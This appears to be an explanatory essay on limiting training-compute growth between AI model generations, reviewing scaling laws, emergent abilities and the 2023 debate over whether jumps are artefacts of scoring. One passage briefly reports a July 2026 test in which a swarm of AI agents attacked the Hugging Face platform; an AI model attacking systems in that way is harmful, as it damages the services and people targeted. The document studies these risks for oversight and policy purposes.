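# Abrupt capability jumps and limits on compute per AI model generation

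## What a limit on compute per model generation is meant to guarantee

Each generation of large AI models has usually taken far more computing power to train than the one before. Many researchers, and lately some heads of AI companies, want progress to come in steps small enough for people to find and fix the faults of one model before the next arrives. A simple way to get such steps would be to limit how much the computing power may grow from one model to the next. The limit works only if a modest increase in computing power brings a modest and predictable increase in capability. Researchers have disagreed about that since the early 2020s, when they first reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones.

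### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the main stage of training, *pre-training*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) at each position in a text. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *post-training*, developers train the model further, for example on hand-picked answers or by rewarding it for solving problems. This turns a text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or write software.

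*Prediction loss* is the average error in this guessing, measured on text that the model never saw in training. The error on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. It is 2.30 if that probability was 10%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%, so a lower loss means better predictions. Prediction loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

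*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has covered, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, a figure that matters in European law, would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by about 4x per year since 2010.

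AI models improve through better training methods as well as more compute. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. *Effective compute* includes this gain. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. If a company trains a new model 18 months after its last one, with four times the compute, its algorithms will have improved by the equivalent of two doublings at that rate, so training compute grows 4x and effective compute grows 16x.

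### Why regulators count compute

A government that wants to monitor the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they exist. Compute suits this purpose unusually well. Heim and Koessler, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, point out that a developer can estimate it from the training plan and calculate it easily before release, whereas no one can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Computing providers know how much a customer used, so they can confirm the figure without seeing any trade secrets. Developers also have a reason not to evade the measure, because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. And because the cost of compute rises in proportion to the amount used, a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities.

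Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a possible source of systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that also used compute to define which models it covered, but the governor vetoed it.

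These thresholds work as filters. A model above the line gets a closer look, which determines what happens next, but no threshold stops anyone from training a larger model. Heim and Koessler support this use and warn against relying on compute for more than that. They consider it a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, so they think it should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer needs. A loose correlation is good enough for a filter, since tests of the model itself will follow. A cap on growth requires a dependable relation between a *change* in compute and a change in ability, which is much harder to establish.

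### The 4x rule and its relatives

The rule under study limits how much training compute a developer may use for a new model, for example to four times that of the last model it deployed. If the last model took 10^26 FLOP, the next may take up to 4 × 10^26, and the one after that up to 1.6 × 10^27. The *compute step* is the ratio of a new model's training compute to its predecessor's, and the *capability step* is the change in what the new model can do compared with its predecessor. The rule limits the compute step in order to bound the capability step.

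The limit is counted from the last model *deployed* because otherwise a company could train several successively larger models in private and release only the largest. The rule protects against being surprised by any single model, but it does little to slow the overall growth of compute. A company that releases one large model a year could increase its compute 4x a year, which matches the historical trend, and a company that managed four generations in a year could increase it 256x.

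*Iterative deployment* needs that protection. It means releasing successive models in modest steps so that problems found in one can be corrected before the next. What people learn from one model about how users misuse it or where its safeguards fail will apply to the next only if the two models are similar. Each step has to be small, so that society can absorb the failures nobody caught, and predictable, because a company cannot prepare a safeguard against an ability it does not expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, illustrates how poorly lessons transfer between very different systems. He compares alignment research on 2023's models, which could not yet act coherently in the world, to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

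The 4x rule doesn't seem to appear in any law or published proposal, though the literature is scattered and a proposal could easily have gone unnoticed. Some companies' safety policies have used a multiple of compute, but to decide when to test a model again rather than to limit compute. The closest proposals limit something other than compute per model generation.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. According to a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the participating countries cap growth in their production of robots and computing hardware at 4x a year. This restrains the world's supply of chips, but a company could still use a much larger share of its chips to train one model. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a pause on all new training runs, after which companies may resume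 if they share their algorithms with one another. Checking compliance looks feasible, at least on paper. In an overview of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States alone: a temporary pause; a requirement that companies use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research done in the open; a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research; and a ceiling on risk as estimated by outside assessors. The compute requirement is the closest to the 4x rule. It would slow a company down by leaving about 5% of its compute for making models more capable, but it would not limit each model's compute to a fixed multiple of the previous model's.

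Company leaders have also proposed limits. Amodei called for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" in a September essay, and in November he published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, the outline would make a new frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, and companies could not train or deploy more capable systems without meeting matching safety standards. The same month, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits on prediction loss "and other measurements". He did not specify an initial limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

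Others want to stop development rather than limit the size of each step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

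### From compute to consequences

A cap on compute is a cap on an input, and what people fear is several links away from it.

The first link the guarantee depends on, between compute and prediction loss, is the most reliable. Researchers have fitted formulas, called *scaling laws*, in which loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Developers can use them to estimate a model's loss before training it.

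Lower loss then has to translate into success on tasks, such as answering an exam question or finding a security hole in a program. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the relation between compute and loss as relatively smooth and consistent, but says that real-world abilities rise with compute "not in a smooth and predictable way". It still considers compute a reasonable basis for estimating a model's base abilities. That is enough for its purpose, since it defends thresholds as filters, and a regulator who only wants to know which models to examine can tolerate occasional jumps in ability.

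The last link, from success on tasks to real consequences, depends on much besides the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to do harm with AI, how able they are, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. They also observe that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so the same fault does more damage. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and did little damage. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with no worse intentions could have caused a catastrophe. A modest gain on a test of hacking skill could therefore have a modest effect or a very large one, depending on whether it lets the model get past existing defences.

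### When the bound holds

Let *x* be the number of doublings of training compute, and let *f*(*x*) be a model's score on some important ability. A 4x step is two doublings, so it changes the score by *f*(*x* + 2) − *f*(*x*). The rule is meant to guarantee that this difference will be small and that people will know roughly how big it is. Three conditions have to hold for that.

The guarantee requires compute to capture every input that matters. If ability also depends on algorithms, data, post-training or the compute that the finished model uses while working on a task (its *inference compute*), then *f* is a function of all of these, and a 4x limit on training compute leaves the others unrestricted. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute. A developer could therefore keep training compute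 constant and still gain more than a full permitted step. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly criticises existing law, arguing that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new abilities, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of the testing organisation METR who, speaking personally, prefers loss to "just compute" as a basis for pacing, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Stating the rule in effective compute would help with this condition, but outsiders find effective compute much harder to measure.

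The capability curve must also not be too steep within one step. This condition can fail in two ways, which people often confuse. The curve can have a true discontinuity, a point on the compute scale at which the ability suddenly appears. It can also be smooth but rise mostly within a single 4x increase in compute.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the odds of success on a task (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) grow by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of compute. If a model succeeds 9% of the time, its successor with 4x the compute will succeed 18% of the time, a modest gain. If the odds instead grow tenfold with each doubling, the curve is just as smooth, but the 4x step multiplies the odds by 100 and raises success from 9% to 91%. A developer who has only these two models cannot distinguish this curve from a discontinuity, and neither can users who first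 encounter the second model at its release. For the purpose of the rule, the steep curve is as bad as a discontinuity.

A tighter cap would restore the guarantee if the curve is steep but continuous, but not if it has a true discontinuity. Along the steep curve, models spaced 1.2x apart in compute would score 9%, 15%, 25%, 38% and so on, with no gap between neighbours larger than about 15 percentage points. It would, however, take nearly eight generations to cover the same increase in compute as one 4x step. With a true discontinuity, some pair of neighbouring models always straddles the jump, however tight the cap. The choice of cap therefore depends on whether the sudden abilities that researchers have reported are true discontinuities or steep stretches of a smooth curve.

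Finally, people must be able to predict the shape of the curve, which is a separate requirement from the curve being gentle. A steep stretch does limited harm if developers know where it is, since they can take smaller steps there and have safeguards ready. Even if the curve has been gentle so far, every new model under the rule is beyond the range anyone has measured, so 4x is a safe step only on the assumption that the next stretch looks like the previous ones. Scaling laws make loss predictable, but abilities are often harder to predict. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss, even though he had the developer's own measurements.

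## 2020 to 2022: average error falls smoothly while single abilities appear suddenly

The link between compute and prediction loss has had a formula since January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, the smallest with fewer than a thousand parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and measured their loss on web text held back from training. If a developer spends its compute as efficiently as possible, they found, the loss is

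*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant, roughly 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The constant depends on details such as the model's vocabulary, but it cancels out of any comparison between two models. Dividing the loss of a new model by that of a predecessor with a quarter of the compute leaves 4^−0.05, or 0.933. A 4x step therefore cuts the loss by about 7%, wherever on the curve the developer starts.

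If a model gives the correct token a probability of 10%, cutting its loss on that token by 7% raises the probability only to 11.7%. Halving the loss requires quadrupling compute ten times, an increase of about a million times. The formula held across eight orders of magnitude in compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend breaking at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

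In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) kept the idea of a smooth law but revised how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models to find the best division. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier team's method of estimating the results of short training runs from the middle of long ones, which makes short runs look worse than they are.

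Their formula also has a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. Only these penalties shrink with scale, so as a model's loss approaches *E*, each 4x step removes a smaller share of the total. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the slope can differ between experimental regimes and recommends treating any such law as a local empirical model. The 7% figure is best read as describing models from around 2020.

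To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Both models used the same compute budget. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to mathematics, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. A rule based on training compute would not have counted Chinchilla as a step up from Gopher.

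### Three-digit addition

The curves for single tasks looked quite different from the curve for average error. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but not specifically to do sums. OpenAI gave each model a prompt with a few solved problems followed by a new one, and counted how often it answered correctly. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

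The smaller models showed almost no sign of this. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares addition scores by model size. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The largest model used about 14 times the compute of the 13-billion one. Under the 2020 scaling law, that much more compute should lower loss by about 12%, but accuracy at addition rose tenfold.

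Average error can fall smoothly while a single ability appears suddenly because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and addition problems make up very little of it. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. If a model goes from giving those answers a 1% probability to giving them 80%, its loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.2, but its average loss falls by only about 0.000004, which is too little to notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than individual days.

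Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the full model scored 60%. A family of Google models that wrote short programs improved very little as their size grew about a hundredfold. The share of correct attempts then rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

### A catalogue of emergent abilities

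Within a few months, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, the definition that most later work uses. As compute increases, the score on such an ability stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also considered whether strict scoring might make abilities appear to jump, which became the central question in the 2023 dispute.

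The definition compares "smaller" and "larger" models without specifying how far apart in compute they must be, which matters a great deal for a limit on compute steps. The table below gives the compute at which seven abilities first appeared, according to Wei and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their list of models, compares this with the compute of the next smaller model in the same family. If the original experimenters did not test that smaller model, the real gap in the evidence is wider.

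| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out intermediate steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10^19 | about 3x |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | about 2x |
| Mathematical word problems, when prompted to reason step by step | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | about 5x |
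| Judging whether its own answers are correct | Anthropic's model, 52 billion | 2.6 × 10^23 | about 4x |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 14x |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (the TruthfulQA test) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | about 40x |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (the Word in Context test) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | about 9x |

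LaMDA and PaLM were Google's models. The thresholds span a nearly 30,000x range in compute, with no obvious pattern. Three-digit arithmetic counts as having emerged at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got 8% of the additions right, so an ability can "appear" well before it becomes useful.

Even a model's own developers could misjudge what more compute would do, as happened with GPT-3 on the Word in Context test. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected a flaw in the architecture or in training a model only to predict the next token, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the design they doubted. Its 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3, while the 540-billion-parameter version used almost nine times more and did significantly better than chance.

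Other evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that Srivastava and colleagues assembled in 2022 from many researchers' contributions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that BIG-bench had two measures of how scores change with scale. *Linearity* measures steady improvement, and *breakthroughness* measures a sudden jump at some model size. Tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing an altered form of arithmetic.

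Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They found that scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks, and they classed 67 as emergent. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the test had too few questions. About a third of the tasks therefore showed a jump, which roughly fits what Ganguli and colleagues wrote: abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare".

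Sorting the tasks took judgement, since someone had to decide what counted as "near" chance. Two members of the team had to agree on every task they labelled emergent. Even so, Berti and colleagues describe the chemical elements task in BIG-bench as a breakthrough, while Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks that improve smoothly. The type of task did not help much in predicting where a jump would come. Tasks involving logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to be emergent, and mathematical tasks were less likely to be than the team expected, although some of the earliest examples were arithmetic tasks.

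The compute threshold for an ability also varied between model families, so a threshold measured in one family is a weak guide to where the same ability will appear in the next. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA had scored near chance, though it had fewer parameters than either and used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text and differences in design may be the reason, but they had no experiment that separated these explanations. Similarly, one team found that a method for training models to follow written instructions only helped those with 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

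### The gap between 13 and 175 billion

None of these graphs can show what happens within a single 4x step in compute if the models on them are further apart than that. In the GPT-3 family, for example, each model up to the one with 13 billion parameters used less than 3x the compute of the one before. The next model used 14x as much, and most of the improvement in addition came in that gap.

Under the 4x rule, a developer starting from the 13-billion model, at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would have had to release at least one intermediate model, using up to 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP, before reaching the compute of the largest. If the odds of a right answer on three-digit addition grew at a constant rate between the two known points, they rose by a factor of about 2.8 with every doubling of compute, and the intermediate model would have got about 40% right. If the ability appeared all at once, the intermediate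 model would have scored either 8% or 80%, and a single permitted step would have contained the whole jump. The two published scores are consistent with both possibilities. Even with smooth growth, the rise from 8% to 40% is large, so the rule would not have kept each change modest.

Other model families had wider gaps. Gopher's training compute increases about 43x between its two largest versions, and Chinchilla's about 66x between the small and large versions tested on MMLU. These gaps are largely due to the cost of large training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, with none at intermediate scale.

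A few cases involve compute increases closer to one 4x step. Anthropic's researchers compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell which of its answers are right. The newer way, which asks the model to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it is true, did better only in the largest model, which had about 4x the compute of the next one down. This is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, because one method can overtake another abruptly while both improve gradually. Google's program-writing models provide a cleaner comparison. Doubling the number of parameters, which would double the compute if both models were trained on the same amount of text, also doubled the success rate, but only to 13%.

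The jump remained, at least on MMLU, when progress was measured by loss instead of compute. Wei and colleagues plotted Gopher's and Chinchilla's scores against perplexity, the exponential of prediction loss, on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The curves had much the same shape as those plotted against compute. Loss and compute were closely correlated for these two model families, but the team warned that this might not last as training methods changed.

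### What Ganguli and colleagues concluded

*Predictability and Surprise* was written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, several of whom, including Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2020 scaling laws. It argued that the smooth curve and the jumps together create a problem that neither would create alone. Because loss falls predictably, a company can work out in advance what a better model will cost and can expect it to be better at most things, which makes a large investment less risky. But particular abilities arrive unpredictably, so the company does not know which abilities it will be releasing. Ganguli and colleagues therefore expected more and more developers to build and deploy ever larger models without being able to foresee the consequences. They also warned that studying harms in smaller models may not reveal what happens in larger ones, although iterative deployment relies on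 learning from smaller models.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also warns that a model may have an ability nobody has thought to test. In one experiment, language models read short descriptions of defendants from a Florida court dataset and predicted whether each would reoffend. The researchers chose this example because they did not want anyone to use a model this way. The models became more accurate with size, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the descriptions mentioned race, the largest model was also more than twice as likely to wrongly predict that a Black defendant would reoffend as that a white one would. This ability had grown gradually and unnoticed, and smaller compute steps would not have revealed it unless someone had run the test.

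They therefore called for governments to fund computing for academic researchers, so that people outside the companies could study large models. They wanted developers to pay people to attack their models before release, a practice called *red teaming*, and they wanted better tools for finding unknown abilities. They suggested experiments with outside oversight of companies, and perhaps regulation later. They also asked for a systematic study of how often the jumps occur, on what kinds of task, and whether any leading indicator predicts them.

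None of these proposals would limit how much larger the next model may be. But the last one matters most to anyone who wants such a limit, because a developer with a reliable leading indicator would know where to scale up in smaller steps.

### What became of the tests

These models are small by later standards. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Simple addition is no longer a useful test. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models do sums, reports that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got every addition problem in the test set right without special training in arithmetic. That model is less than a twentieth of the size of the GPT-3 model that got 80%. This doesn't show that the ability now needs less compute, because small models are now trained on far more text than GPT-3 was, as Hoffmann and colleagues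 advised.

BIG-bench is no longer a frontier test, but researchers still use its results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses results from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult tasks, to study what such scores measure. Kearns describes an "evaluation crisis" in which models beat the average person on many benchmarks, but some models have seen the questions during training, some answer keys are wrong, and rewording a question can change a score drastically. These faults make it harder to tell a real jump in ability from a change in the test or the training text. Model size was still the strongest predictor of performance in the results he studied.

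## 2023: the argument that the jumps come from the scoring

Wei and colleagues had suspected that strict scoring might make gradual progress look sudden. In the spring of 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, developed that suspicion into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that models improve smoothly, and that jumps appear only when researchers convert the models' answers into certain kinds of score. If they are right, a limit on the increase in compute between model generations is easier to defend, because smaller increases can break up a steep but smooth rise in ability, but not a true discontinuity.

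### Smooth loss, sudden score

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as a model grows. Then the probability that the model gives to the correct token, *p*, rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the correct answer is *L* tokens long and that the examiner uses an *all-or-nothing metric* such as exact match, which gives credit only for a wholly correct answer. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

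accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer ten tokens long, this gives:

| Probability of each correct token, *p* | Loss per token | Average number of correct tokens out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct tokens but hardly changes the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds one and a half correct tokens and lifts the score by 49 points. A researcher who plots only the exact-match score sees a flat line followed by a sharp rise.

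A *continuous metric* gives credit in proportion to how close the model's answer is to correct. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct the answer. This distance is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), so it falls as steadily as *p* rises.

The formula is only approximate, because a model's errors are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this but defend the approximation by arguing that the resulting curves look like the published ones.

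Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer can be a single letter. A model gets full credit if it rates the correct option as the most likely, and none otherwise. With two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 49% scores zero, and a slightly better model that gives it 51% scores one. The continuous alternative is the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. It would move only from 0.26 to 0.24. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply at a certain point.

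Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will most likely get none of 100 questions right, and so score the same as a model with no ability. A gradual rise can also look like a jump when there are few large models to test.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI let outsiders query at the time. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

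Under exact match, the scores jumped when the answer was four or five digits long. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and performance improved gradually with model size. Only the scoring differed, so the comparison isolates its effect. They also generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, as *p*^*L* predicts.

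Berti and colleagues, whose survey examines these results closely, are not persuaded. They point out that some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 even though only one token is wrong. This is a fair objection to using edit distance to measure arithmetic skill. It matters less if the aim is only to detect progress earlier than exact match can, though a model could also improve its edit distance by getting the easy digits right while learning nothing about the hard ones.

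They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of results with more test questions. On a linear axis, accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. Both sides have a point, because the smaller models did have some ability that a short test would have missed, but the largest model was still far more useful.

The spacing of the models is a bigger problem for a compute limit. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next one down. Four points near a smooth curve cannot show whether the curve is smooth within a single 4x step.

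### Two metrics in BIG-bench

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so the team turned to published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that if the abilities themselves emerged, a jump should show up under any reasonable metric. They calculated an *emergence score* for each combination of task, metric and model family by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by the typical gap between models of neighbouring size. At most five of the 39 metrics showed any jumps. More than 92% of the BIG-bench cases on Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities used one of two all-or-nothing metrics, multiple-choice grade or exact match.

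The 92% would mean less if nearly all BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, so the jumps could have appeared under other metrics but did not. Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models of increasing size that got 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The criticism is sound, but it affects only the automatic count and not Wei's hand-made list, which did not depend on the cut-off.

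BIG-bench also held the raw outputs of the LaMDA models, so the team could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly. According to Berti and colleagues, this test covered only three tasks, and LaMDA had not jumped on one of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that jumps on two other multiple-choice exams remain under the Brier score.

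Chance may also explain some apparent jumps. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, though Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million. With that many combinations, noise alone could make a few look like jumps.

### Producing jumps on purpose

For their last test, the team tried to create emergent abilities in computer vision, where nobody had reported any and researchers normally use gradual measures of error. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, a sharp jump appeared at a certain size. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only if the network classified every character in a set correctly.

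In the AIhub interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda described this as the reverse of the language-model experiment. The team had removed jumps by making the metric less strict, and now produced them by making it stricter. The vision results show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

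The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and some readers thought it settled the matter. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) said there was no need to worry about stumbling onto human-level AI, and quoted Schaeffer as saying, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues.

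The paper's own claims were less sweeping, though its wording was inconsistent. One caption in the May 2023 version concluded that emergent abilities "are created by" the researcher's choice of metrics. In the conference version, the caption opens with the same claim but concludes only that the choice of metrics can explain the observations. The conference version also says that nothing in the paper implies that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and allows that some may be genuinely abrupt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

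### Wei's replies

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 catalogue, answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps disappear under a softer metric, but held that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any scheme for partial credit would be arbitrary.

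Koyejo takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). The article uses a similar example, in which 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

 

Wei is right for anyone who relies on the answer. But exact match does not record the difference between a model that produces 37 and one that produces −2.591, and that difference is useful for working out whether the next model will succeed.

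Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one. His own team had found loss improving in small models whose accuracy was stuck near chance, but could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise. The Stanford paper does not refute this, because Schaeffer and colleagues explained curves that others had already published and did not forecast a large model's score from small ones and then check the forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that because the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, the abilities "are still unpredictable". Schaeffer returned to the problem of prediction in 2024.

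Even with the right formula, such a forecast is very sensitive to small errors in *p*. A developer who expects *p* to be 0.90 when it turns out to be 0.95 will forecast 35% on a ten-token answer and see 60%. On a 30-token answer, the forecast would be 4% and the result 21%.

Wei also answered the argument that jumps look sudden only because researchers plot compute on a logarithmic axis. He redrew one graph on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. He defended the logarithmic axis on the grounds that developers scale their models by multiples. The 4x rule is a multiple too, so the logarithmic axis is the right one for judging it.

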